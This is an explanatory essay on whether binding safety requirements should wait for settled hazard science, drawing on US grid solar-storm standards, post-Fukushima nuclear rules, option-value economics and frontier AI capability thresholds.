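# Whether mandatory safety requirements should wait for mature hazard science

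## What would it mean for a safety requirement to wait for the science?

A severe solar storm might cause a power company's transformers to fail, but nobody yet knows how severe such storms get or which transformers would fail. Should the law make the company protect them now, or let it wait until researchers finish the studies? Regulators face similar questions about chemicals, floods and, more recently, the most capable AI systems. In each case, the hazard (the source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is) could be catastrophic, but the hazard science is unfinished. Hazard science is the methods and data researchers use to estimate how severe a hazard can be, how often it occurs and what it would damage.

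Some people want binding rules at once, while others want a deferral, which would postpone a binding duty until a date, a finding or a standard arrives. In 2012, for example, a witness for the US electricity industry told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that it was "premature" to decide whether to develop mandatory rules on solar storms before system-wide studies were complete (FERC, *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances*, 2013). "Waiting for the science" is too vague to argue about unless we know which piece of knowledge is missing and which duty would wait for it.

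### What can be immature

A regulator who wants to protect people from a hazard needs to know how severe the event can be, how often it occurs, what is vulnerable to it, and whether the proposed remedy works. Specialists in natural disasters make a similar division. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide on a United Nations website, separates the hazard from exposure (the people, buildings and other assets in its path) and from vulnerability (the features that make them susceptible to harm). For a regulator, assessing exposure and vulnerability usually means asking what would break. Whether a remedy works is strictly a question of engineering or medicine rather than hazard science, but doubt about it can also be a reason to request delay.

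The science of a hazard can be mature in some respects and immature in others. Suppose a town lies below a mountain lake held back by a wall of loose rubble that a glacier left. Engineers can calculate from the lake's measured volume that a breach would put four metres of water in the main street. Nobody knows how often such a wall gives way, because church records mention only one flood in 300 years, and a single event is compatible with a wide range of estimates. Nobody has checked which houses have foundations that would hold. The remedy is a siphon that draws water over the wall to lower the lake, and engineers have understood siphons for centuries. The science in this invented town is therefore mature on severity and the remedy, but immature on frequency and vulnerability. In a town with two centuries of flood records and an untested flood barrier design, it would be more mature on frequency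 than on the remedy.

How much the gaps matter depends on what the town council wants to do. Suppose a 1 million siphon would prevent a flood that would cost the town 200 million. On money alone, the council needs to know only whether the chance of a flood during the siphon's working life is above half a percent. Moving the whole town uphill for 150 million makes sense only if the chance is above 75%. One entry in the church records may be enough to settle the argument about the siphon, but it is nowhere near enough to justify the move.

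Scientists and regulators may also disagree about whether a finding is mature because they fear different mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that in ordinary research, scientists guard mainly against false positives, since a false claim distorts later work. In regulation, a false negative, such as the belief that a dangerous substance is safe, can be disastrous. A toxicologist can therefore be right that nobody has established a link between a chemical and a disease, while a regulator is right that the evidence is strong enough to restrict the chemical. Critics of applying different standards reply that people who consistently give extra weight to evidence of danger will end up with distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good.

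### Which duty would wait

A legal requirement can oblige a company or a public body to do several rather different things, and each would wait for something different.

- *Study the hazard.* The operator must investigate the danger, or its own exposure to it. It makes little sense for this duty to wait for the results, since the study is how the results arrive. It can sensibly wait for an agreed method, because ten operators with ten methods may produce ten studies that nobody can compare.
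- *Disclose.* The operator must publish what it already knows, or report it to a regulator: test results, accidents, safety plans. Nobody has to settle the severity or frequency of the hazard first. What may be missing is agreement on what counts as an accident, or as a result worth reporting.
- *Prepare.* The operator must write emergency plans, train staff or stock spare parts. A rough picture of the event is enough for most of this, though not for all of it. An evacuation route along the valley floor could be worse than none.
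- *Install protection.* The operator must build, refit or restrict something. Here the builder often needs a number, the design basis, which is the severity of event that equipment must by rule withstand. If the number later proves wrong, somebody may have to tear out concrete.
- *Obtain approval.* The operator must satisfy a regulator before it starts or carries on. What has to mature is a test that can serve as proof.

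Duties to study and disclose differ from the others in this list because they produce knowledge that the others need. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after the governor asked for advice on regulating AI. They judged the evidence on several AI risks inconclusive and therefore favored public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. These duties still take up staff time, and a company that publishes a weakness may help someone exploit it.

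"Wait for the science" is most confusing when applied to approval requirements, because it can describe two opposite policies. A government could delay the requirement and let companies carry on without permission in the meantime, or it could delay the activity until the applicant has the evidence. The policies differ in who bears the burden of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who would place that burden on the applicant usually ask for proof of safety up to some threshold, rather than absolute certainty. If no existing test could provide that proof, the approval requirement would work as a ban.

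The burden of proof also affects how quickly the science matures. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whose work the encyclopedia summarizes, points out that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to gather evidence. If the company can instead sell the product until someone else proves harm, it may prefer not to look for it.

### Analysis first, protection first, or both in parallel

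Sequencing is the order and timing in which duties to study, disclose, protect and seek approval take effect. The basic choice is where in that order to put the baseline analysis, the first agreed study of a hazard and the systems exposed to it. Engineers can use this analysis to plan protection.

Under *analysis first*, nobody has to install protection until the baseline analysis is done. This is the textbook approach, which the economist Alan Randall calls ordinary risk management. Scientists identify the possible outcomes and estimate their size and likelihood, then officials compare responses, commonly by adding up costs and benefits. The resulting protection has a good chance of fitting the danger, but the town remains at risk from the full lake while the geologists work.

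Under *protection first*, the regulator orders some mitigation, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, before the analysis is complete. The order is usually a provisional requirement, which binds now, on incomplete evidence, and which the regulator intends to revise as evidence arrives. Toxicologists, for example, take a dose that proved acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people, so 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight becomes 0.5. The division allows for uncertainties such as the step from animals to humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a default of this kind is not a finding about the chemical. Officials act as if the chemical were that dangerous until they learn more. If it turns out to be less dangerous, companies will already have paid for the precaution.

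Under *both in parallel*, study and protection start together, and the protection changes as results come in. The council might hire a siphon and immediately lower the lake by two metres while geologists drill into the wall to find out whether the town needs anything more. If the geologists also measure seepage as the water drops, lowering the lake produces data as well as protecting the town. Randall wants precautionary remedies to do both, and thinks weaker evidence and a smaller threat should be enough to trigger a remedy that is more likely to produce evidence. After the drilling, the council may still find that it should have saved the siphon money for a tunnel.

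These orders apply to particular duties, and one statute can mix them. It might require disclosure immediately, emergency plans within a year, and new equipment only after a baseline analysis. Whichever order they choose, officials must still decide whether to allow a substance of doubtful safety on the market while they wait for evidence.

### What the precautionary principle rules out

People arguing against delay most often quote Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It calls on states to apply a "precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities, to protect the environment. The governments at Rio agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

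On one reading, Principle 15 limits the reasons that officials may give for delay but does not prescribe an action. Officials may not justify delay solely by saying that they are not fully certain. They may still argue that the measure costs too much, that it would not work, that a different measure would work better, or that the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this reading as an argumentative or "meta" principle.

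The qualifying words matter as well. Lacking *full* certainty is a much smaller gap than lacking any evidence. It is also hard to call a measure cost-effective without some evidence that it works, so ignorance about the remedy may still be a good reason to wait even when ignorance about the hazard is not.

One stronger version came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed that precautionary measures "should be taken" even where science has not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. This wording still does not specify which measure to take. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a usable rule must specify how bad the harm must be, how much one must know about it, and which precaution then follows. He adds a consistency test, which is that the rule must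 not also advise against the precaution it recommends. A rule could fail this test in the town below the lake if lowering the water might itself disturb the wall.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues place these models at the top of a wider class, foundation models. Developers build foundation models with large amounts of data and computing power, and the models can serve many purposes. What counts as frontier AI changes quickly, even while researchers are studying it. Newer models have long since overtaken two of the examples the paper gave in March 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

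A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. In safety work, it mainly tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Testers may give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, or ask specialists to probe it for dangerous behavior. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards are supposed to apply. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

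The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a clear example of the mechanism. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy paired capability levels with the mitigations each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

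The design puts analysis first, since the safeguards depend on the test result. It is hard to apply when the test gives no clear result. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. By February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some of the company's models had clearly approached its thresholds, but its staff could not tell whether the models had passed them. The company applied the relevant safeguards anyway. Six months later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

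A company can settle such a case by its own policy, but a legislature has to decide whether to make every developer do the same while evaluation science is still immature. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, but serious harm may occur while it waits for conclusive data.

Knowledge about AI can be mature in one respect and immature in another. A capability evaluation mainly informs estimates of severity, meaning what a model could do in the wrong hands. It does not show how many people would try to misuse the model, how well a hospital's network would withstand them, or whether the developer's safeguards would hold. Even on severity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether they refer to the model's raw ability or to its ability in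 particular circumstances, such as when a novice or an expert attacker is using it. A developer that doesn't account for expert attackers in its tests may underestimate the risk.

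## What happened when US grid and nuclear regulators acted on unfinished science?

Two US agencies issued safety requirements before the hazard science was settled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, ordered new backup measures in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, and told plant owners to restudy their flood and earthquake hazards in the meantime. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the electricity grid, ordered protection against solar storms in May 2013, before there was agreement on how large a storm to plan for. Both agencies began with duties that did not depend on the unsettled hazard estimates and left the rest for a second stage. FERC's second stage became a binding rule, but the NRC decided by one vote not to make its second stage a general requirement.

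### How a solar storm drives current through transformers

When the sun ejects charged particles towards the earth, they arrive 17 to 96 hours later and disturb the earth's magnetic field. The changing magnetic field produces an electric field along the ground, which engineers measure in volts per kilometre (V/km). FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), also known as Order 851, explains that this field acts as a voltage source for long conductors such as transmission lines. A field of 2 V/km produces a difference of 300 volts between the ends of a 150 km line that runs parallel to it. Current then flows up from the ground through a transformer at one end, along the line, and back into the ground through a transformer at the other.

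Three hundred volts is small compared with the hundreds of thousands that such a line normally carries, but the storm pushes current in one direction for seconds or minutes at a time, and engineers design transformers for current that reverses 120 times a second. The steady current magnetizes the transformer's iron core so much that during half of every cycle the core can't be magnetized any further, which engineers call half-cycle saturation. The surplus magnetic field spills into other metal parts and heats them. The transformer also distorts the current, which can make protective devices disconnect healthy equipment, and it absorbs reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage.

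A geomagnetic storm can overheat a single transformer or lower the voltage across a region until the grid collapses. Québec's blackout of March 1989 was a regional collapse that began when distorted currents tripped the equipment supporting the grid's voltage. The electric fields that a storm induces are stronger near the magnetic poles and over rock that conducts electricity poorly, so the same storm may be harmless in one state and dangerous in another.

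### Operating procedures first

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts reliability standards, and FERC approves them or directs NERC to change them. An approved standard is legally binding.

Order 779, issued in May 2013, required NERC to submit a standard on operating procedures within six months of the order taking effect, and a second standard within 18 months. Under the second standard, companies would assess what a severe storm would do to their systems and plan how to protect them. NERC could wait until the second standard to define the size of that storm, known as the design basis.

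FERC approved the standard on procedures, EOP-010-1, in Order 797 in June 2014. Each transmission operator had to develop, maintain and carry out a procedure for limiting a storm's effects. With a day's warning, operators can take steps such as postponing maintenance, starting spare generators and reducing the load on a fragile transformer. These steps do not require agreement on how bad a once-in-a-century storm would be. But FERC did not regard procedures as a substitute for the later standard. It had already ruled in Order 779 that companies could not consider only procedures and training when planning their protection, although these might be enough if the assessments confirmed it.

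NERC submitted the assessment standard, TPL-007-1, in January 2015, and FERC approved it in Order 830 in September 2016. The standard covers networks with grounded transformers connected at 200,000 volts or more. Every five years, the responsible companies must model a benchmark storm, check whether voltages would stay within acceptable limits, and calculate the current through each transformer. If a transformer would carry at least 75 amperes per phase (a power line carries three parallel currents, called phases), its owner must study whether it would overheat. If the system as a whole fails the test, the company must write a corrective action plan, which may include new equipment.

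### Where 8 volts per kilometre came from

NERC wanted the benchmark to represent a storm that occurs about once in 100 years, but it had only about 20 years of suitable data, recorded from 1993 to 2013 at 39 magnetic observatories in Northern Europe. NERC's team took four groups of stations, each spanning a square about 500 km wide, and averaged the readings within each group. They then calculated the electric field that these disturbances would produce over Québec's rock, which geologists understand well. They estimated statistically that a once-in-a-century storm would produce a peak field of 8 V/km at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude, which is measured relative to the magnetic poles rather than the geographic ones. To show how the field would rise and fall over several days, they used an Ottawa observatory's recording of the 1989 storm.

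Averaging can greatly understate the field at a particular transformer. Suppose that at one moment the readings from four stations imply fields of 4, 5, 7 and 16 V/km. The average is 8, but a transformer beside the fourth station is exposed to 16. NERC's drafters defended the method by arguing that voltage collapse is a regional event, so using local peaks would overstate the danger of collapse. That is a good reason to average when assessing whether a region's grid will stay up, but a poor one when assessing whether a particular transformer will overheat.

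To find the field at a particular site, the standard multiplies the reference value by a factor for latitude and a factor for the ground:

E = 8 × α × β, where α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

Here L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees. The standard keeps α between 0.1 and 1.0, and β ranges from 0.21 to 1.17 depending on the rock. A hypothetical substation at 50 degrees, on ground with a β of 0.8, has an α of 0.31, so its benchmark field is 8 × 0.31 × 0.8, or about 2 V/km. Along a 150 km line parallel to the field, the storm would induce about 300 volts. If the circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms per phase, that voltage drives 60 amperes through each phase, which is below the 75 amperes at which the owner must study overheating.

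FERC accepted the benchmark in Order 830 but was uneasy about relying on averages alone because this use of averaging was new and little studied. It told NERC to revise the definition, collect more measurements, set deadlines for corrective plans and run a research program. NERC responded in January 2018 with TPL-007-2, which added a supplemental event for local peaks. Its reference field is 12 V/km, without averaging, and an owner must study overheating at 85 amperes per phase.

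At the invented substation, the supplemental field is about 3 V/km. (The standard has separate ground factors for this event, but the example keeps 0.8 for simplicity.) The result depends heavily on how much of the line lies under the local peak.

| Field along the 150 km line | Voltage | Current per phase | Must the owner study overheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 2 V/km throughout | 300 V | 60 A | No (threshold 75 A) |
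| Supplemental, 3 V/km throughout | 450 V | 90 A | Yes (threshold 85 A) |
| 3 V/km on 50 km, 2 V/km on the rest | 350 V | 70 A | No (threshold 85 A) |

A real study would solve for the whole network and for fields in every direction. But the last two rows show why the size of a local peak, which nobody knew well in 2018, was worth arguing about.

### The 2018 dispute over local peaks

Under TPL-007-2, a company had to fix weaknesses it found with the benchmark event, but if it found that the supplemental event would cause cascading failures, it only had to evaluate possible actions. In May 2018 FERC proposed to close this gap by requiring corrective action plans for both events. NERC, several utilities and five trade associations for power companies and large industrial customers (APPA, EEI, ELCON, LPPC and NRECA) objected. The associations set out their case in *Comments of the American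 Public Power Association, the Edison Electric Institute*.

Some objections had little to do with immature science. NERC argued that existing duties already gave enough protection, since companies had to consider mitigation, operators had storm procedures, and equipment installed for the benchmark event would also help against local peaks. FERC replied that a company could conclude that mitigation was necessary and still not have to carry it out. The procedures bound only transmission operators and would not fix every weakness. Protection against the benchmark event might also cover a local peak, but where it did not, nobody had to address the remaining risk.

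The trade associations also argued that local peaks might damage individual machines but were unlikely to start a cascading outage, and that Congress had created reliability standards to protect the bulk power system rather than particular assets. This was probably their best point, because better measurements would not necessarily resolve it. FERC replied briefly that NERC had acknowledged the potential for severe local impacts, and that it saw no basis for treating the two events differently. But the proposed duty would apply only where a company's own assessment had found a vulnerability. If the associations were right that local peaks rarely threaten the system, few companies would have much to fix.

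The opponents' first scientific objection was that there were too few observations. NERC had built the supplemental event from a small number of recorded local peaks, which gave only a general idea of how large an area a peak covers. The trade associations called these characteristics "unproven" and quoted NERC on how hard it is to assign probabilities to extreme storms without good recordings from before the 1980s. But that quotation comes from NERC's description of the *benchmark* event, for which the associations supported mandatory mitigation. FERC similarly argued that the 500 km squares behind the benchmark were a subjective choice, so uncertainty about area could not justify mandatory mitigation for one event and not the other. This shows that the industry was applying its standard of proof unevenly, but not that 12 V/km was the right number.

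NERC predicted that cautious planners would respond to the uncertainty by applying the local peak to their entire planning area, so 12 V/km would in practice replace 8 V/km. In the table above, that raises the current from 70 to 90 amperes. FERC answered that the standard did not require this and that companies could test different sizes of peak. NERC doubted that such tests would help, because the models of the ground and the transformers were already so uncertain. FERC was right about the text of the standard, but a planner who expects an audit may still apply the local peak everywhere to avoid criticism.

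The computer models were also a concern. Vendors said their commercial software could represent local peaks, but NERC said that planners had hardly used those features and that nobody had checked whether different programs gave consistent results. The trade associations added that the work was still largely manual. FERC was not persuaded, because solar storms had only recently entered the reliability standards and no rule yet required anyone to model local peaks, so it was "not unexpected" that planners had little experience with the tools. NERC had not claimed that the tools couldn't model local peaks.

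FERC's reasoning also applies outside power grids. If regulators wait until a method is widely used, and companies have no reason to use it until regulators act, the wait may never end. But FERC had explained why the tools were unused without showing that they were accurate, and NERC's concern about inconsistent results remained.

The associations had a stronger argument about hardware. A blocking device fitted to a transformer's ground connection can stop the storm current from entering. They knew of only one in the field, on a single remote transformer. It came from the only available supplier, had experienced only weak storms, and had never protected the kind of transformer that connects a power station to the grid. Installing many of them might have unforeseen side effects. FERC found no technical barriers to complying with the new duty, and a corrective plan need not involve a blocking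 device. The associations also conceded that the existing duty to mitigate the benchmark event would "push industry to develop and test such devices". They wanted industry to learn from that work before the duty expanded.

They therefore proposed addressing the benchmark first and local peaks later. Idaho Power, a utility, made the same request, and NERC promised to review the standard once its research program was complete. NERC expected the last results by early 2020 but warned that research can take longer than planned. FERC replied that the relevant study of local peaks should be finished before the revised standard was due, and that researchers and drafters could "operate in parallel and share information". The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and hydroelectric plants, supported FERC because it thought finding weaknesses without fixing them was a poor use of money.

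In November 2018 FERC gave NERC 12 months from the date TPL-007-2 took effect to submit a standard requiring plans for both events. It also tightened the deadlines. NERC had wanted to let companies extend them without prior approval when something beyond their control, such as a slow permit or a late delivery, held up the work. FERC accepted those reasons but required each extension to be decided individually before the delay began. Otherwise, a known weakness would already have gone unrepaired by the time an auditor found the excuse inadequate.

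### What happened after the order

The resulting standard, TPL-007-4, took effect on October 1, 2020. Companies had until January 1, 2023, to complete their assessments and until January 1, 2024, to produce corrective plans. They then have two years to make changes that need no hardware and four years to install hardware. The hardware deadline for the first round of plans falls around the start of 2028, almost 15 years after Order 779, and later for any company that gets an extension.

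In May 2024, four months after the plans were due, the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades hit, and the North American grid came through without a major blackout. The storm reached about −410 nanoteslas on the Dst index, a worldwide measure of how far a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator, compared with −589 in March 1989. So it did not test the grid against a once-in-a-century storm.

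Measurements from such a storm are easy to misuse. A field calculated from one observatory's readings is a local value, so it should be compared with the 12 V/km event, after adjusting for latitude and ground, rather than with the benchmark, which is an average over 500 km. An instrument on a transformer's ground connection typically records the sum of the currents in three phases, so a reading of 90 amperes means about 30 per phase, well below the 75-ampere threshold.

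Critics of the standard think the benchmark is far too low. On March 9, 2026, two advocacy groups, the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition, asked FERC in their *Complaint and Petition* (2026) to have the grid assessed against a field of 85 V/km and to let utilities charge customers for the assessment and for protecting the grid. They argue that NERC left out the 1921 storm, which they say produced 20 V/km, and so failed to cover the worst storm of the past century. They also claim that a one-time investment of about $4 billion would end losses of $10 billion a year. They doubt that emergency procedures would work, because nobody has tested whether large circuit breakers can interrupt strong storm currents.

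The 85 V/km figure comes from standards for the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, so it is little help in estimating how large a solar storm can be. The 1921 figure is more relevant, but it cannot be a regional average like NERC's because no dense network of magnetic observatories existed then. It therefore does not by itself refute the 8 V/km benchmark. It is stronger evidence against the supplemental event, which is supposed to represent local peaks, although a fair comparison would still have to adjust for latitude and rock.

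NERC asked FERC to reject the complaint and said its existing standards were sufficient, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026). FERC had denied the complaint by the end of August. In a concurrence in FERC's *Docket No. EL26-49-000* (2026), one commissioner welcomed NERC already being on the fourth version of its standard and urged engineers and scientists to keep improving how they monitor and model storms.

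### US reactors after Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, sent a tsunami more than 14 metres high into the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, whose owner had earlier put off acting on a higher tsunami estimate while experts reviewed it. The earthquake and the wave knocked out most of the plant's power. In July an NRC task force concluded that American reactors posed no imminent risk but recommended improvements in 12 areas. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), staff then sorted the proposals by how soon the agency could act on them. The top tier held the measures with the greatest safety benefit that could start without unnecessary delay. Measures that needed more technical assessment or depended on the results of other work went into lower tiers.

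On March 12, 2012, the NRC ordered every plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power. Owners had to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool and protect the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, which they did largely with portable pumps and generators. A separate order required reliable gauges of the water level in spent fuel pools. The value of these measures was clear without new estimates of floods or earthquakes, since a spare generator is useful whether a flood, an earthquake or something unexpected has cut the power.

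The same day, the NRC sent owners formal requests for information, which required them to inspect their existing defenses and recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites. Many of the original calculations were decades old, and at many sites the new ones produced higher values. The orders had left open whether owners should protect their emergency equipment against the hazard assumed in the plant's original design or the recalculated one. The choice mattered because a flood that disabled the plant could also fill the shed where the portable generator was stored.

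The NRC's staff drafted a rule that would have required protection against the restudied hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. The final rule made the 2012 orders permanent regulation, but owners must protect the equipment only against natural events no more severe than those in the plant's original design basis.

The majority (Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright) preferred to deal with the reassessed hazards plant by plant. The new estimates differed greatly between sites. At some plants the existing defenses had enough margin, and at others the owner might need to raise a wall or move a shed. The NRC's staff was reviewing each site's results and could still order changes where warranted, so the majority saw no need for a general requirement.

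The majority also relied on the NRC's backfit rule, which limits when the agency may impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip the cost comparison if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The Commission had used that exception for the 2012 order on backup power. The majority did not think that a general duty to meet the restudied hazards qualified for the exception, or that the staff had justified it on costs and benefits.

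Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for outdated hazards, even though the restudies were meant to find out what could really happen at each site. The NRC had requested and received modern estimates, then wrote a rule that ignored them. An information request can require an owner to produce a study but not to build anything, so any further protection would depend on the agency pursuing plants one at a time.

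The majority's approach could still have led to sensible results at every plant, but it relied on the backfit test, which is hard to pass when hazard science is immature. To show that a higher floodwall is worth its cost, the NRC needs to know how often the larger flood occurs, and for rare floods this is often the least certain number. Doubt about the hazard then counts against the new requirement, even when the best estimate of the hazard has gone up.

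The two cases also overlapped in one NRC decision. In February 2011, a month before Fukushima, the Foundation for Resilient Societies petitioned the NRC to require that plants be able to cool their spent fuel through a very long blackout, such as a solar storm might cause. The NRC denied the petition in May 2025. Secure the Grid Coalition (2025) complains that the agency justified the denial partly by citing TPL-007-4. If this account is right, the NRC treated the grid regulator's provisional number as a reason not to require protection of its own.

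### The 2026 proposal for "data-backed thresholds"

The NRC may soon change how it decides which events a plant must withstand. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations and, where feasible, to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulations. A draft guide would set the thresholds for sorting events into categories, each requiring a different depth of analysis. The proposed rule also covers construction, emergency planning and license renewal, and the NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

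Clear thresholds would make decisions more predictable, and owners could stop spending money on extremely unlikely accidents. But it is hard to decide what counts as data for a rare event. Suppose a river has not overtopped a site in 150 years of records. From those records alone, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 2%. If the threshold were one in 10,000 years, the records could not show whether the flood was more or less likely than that, and the answer would come from a model. Much therefore depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to include an uncertain event in the design basis or on those who want to exclude it.

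Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the NRC unveiled the proposal on July 1, 2026. The public had 45 days to comment after the proposal was formally published. It was still a proposal in September, when Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* noted that the NRC had taken comments on eight proposed rules over July and August.

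### Why the second stage arrived on the grid but not at reactors

FERC decided to require protection before it knew what the research would find. Order 779 told NERC to require both assessments and protection, and set a deadline. When NERC later proposed to assess local peaks without fixing the weaknesses, it had to persuade FERC, which could object that its original instructions had called for both. In 2012 the NRC asked only for the restudied hazards, so that it could consider later whether each site needed more protection. Its staff therefore had to persuade the commissioners to add a requirement for protection, a few months after NERC's 2018 dispute with FERC.

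The legal tests also made it easier for FERC to act than for the NRC. FERC may direct NERC to change a standard when it considers the change appropriate for carrying out the reliability law, and in 2018 it was satisfied that companies could comply. It did not have to prove that the benefits of protection against local peaks exceeded the costs. The NRC generally must prove that a new requirement's benefits exceed its costs before imposing it on an existing plant.

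The success of the first stage may also have weakened the argument for the second. Once every reactor site had portable pumps and generators, the remaining risk was smaller, and so was the benefit of doing more. Grid operating procedures left more of the problem unsolved because they do not stop the current from entering a transformer. Two cases are limited evidence, though, especially when one more vote at the NRC would have produced the opposite result.

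The comparison also depends on whether one counts rules or equipment. The grid rules impose the more complete set of duties, but some of the hardware may not be in place until 2028. The reactors had most of their backup equipment before the 2019 rule, so the NRC estimated the rule's additional cost at only about $110,000 per site.

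## When is it rational to wait for better knowledge?

When FERC and the NRC decided what to require, both expected better estimates within a few years. Economists have studied this kind of decision in general terms since the 1970s, and they find that waiting has a value of its own when a choice can't be undone and knowledge that might change it is expected. A regulator has to weigh that value against the harm that may happen while it waits.

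### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that people could develop now or leave wild. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the wild land is worth. Suppose that development would be worth 10, and that the wild land will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 9 on average, so a planner who must decide today would build. A planner who can wait to learn its value would build if it is 4 and preserve the land if it is 14, which gives an average of 12. Waiting therefore gains 2 on average, and is better than building today if the delay itself loses less than that.

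Also in 1974, Henry developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Economists call the extra 2 the option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Information has value here only if it could change the decision. For the town below the glacial lake, the siphon was worth its price if the chance of a flood was above half a percent. A study that narrowed the estimate from between 3% and 20% to 10% would not change the council's decision to buy the siphon, because even 3% is above that threshold.

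The argument began as a case for protecting wilderness, but industry can use it too. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most investment spending is sunk, so a company can't recover it if it changes its mind. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says a company should make such an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A utility that fits equipment to its transformers and then learns that solar storms are milder than expected has wasted the money. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the same reasoning to regulations, which are also hard to reverse because governments rarely repeal them.

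Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in a flood. Each side can truthfully say that the mistake the other would rather risk is irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait. The two sides need to compare how large and how likely each mistake is.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hazard is severe. If it is severe and unmitigated, it has a 5% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000. If it isn't severe, it does no harm. Full mitigation costs 20 and removes the danger. Researchers are running a study that will show whether the hazard is severe.

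Protecting now costs 20. If the study finished today, the regulator would order protection only in the 10% of cases where it was needed, at an average cost of 2, saving 18. A real study takes time, so waiting makes sense only if the expected loss during the study is less than 18.

If a study takes five years, the chance that a severe hazard strikes before the results arrive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that the hazard is severe and by the loss of 1,000 gives an expected loss of 22.6. Adding 2 for later mitigation brings the total for waiting to 24.6, which is worse than protecting now. If the study takes two years, the expected loss is 9.8 and the total is 11.8, so waiting is much better. The two options break even when the study takes about 3.9 years.

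Suppose an interim measure that costs 4 cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 5% to 2% while the study runs. With the five-year study, the expected loss falls to 9.6. Adding 4 for the interim measure and 2 for later mitigation brings the total to 15.6, the lowest of the three.

| Length of study | Protect fully now | Wait | Interim measure, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
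| 2 years | 20 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 years | 20 | 24.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 years | 20 | 42.1 | 24.3 |

The interim measure is the cheapest option when the study takes between about 1.4 and 7.5 years. For shorter studies, the measure isn't worth its cost, and for longer ones, the regulator should order full protection immediately.

The interim measure also makes the decision less sensitive to the 10% estimate. If the true chance of severity were 8%, waiting five years would be slightly cheaper than protecting now, and regulators can't expect researchers to tell 8% from 10% while hazard science is immature. But the interim measure is the cheapest choice for any chance between about 3% and 14%, so people who disagree a good deal about the hazard could still agree on it. The operating procedures that FERC required first were roughly this kind of measure.

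### Changing the assumptions

The example is simplified. In it, the study costs nothing, finishes on time and gives the right answer, and the loss happens at most once. A loss of 1,000 is treated as 50 times as bad as a cost of 20, and money spent in five years counts the same as money spent today. Full mitigation works immediately, costs the same later and has no resale value.

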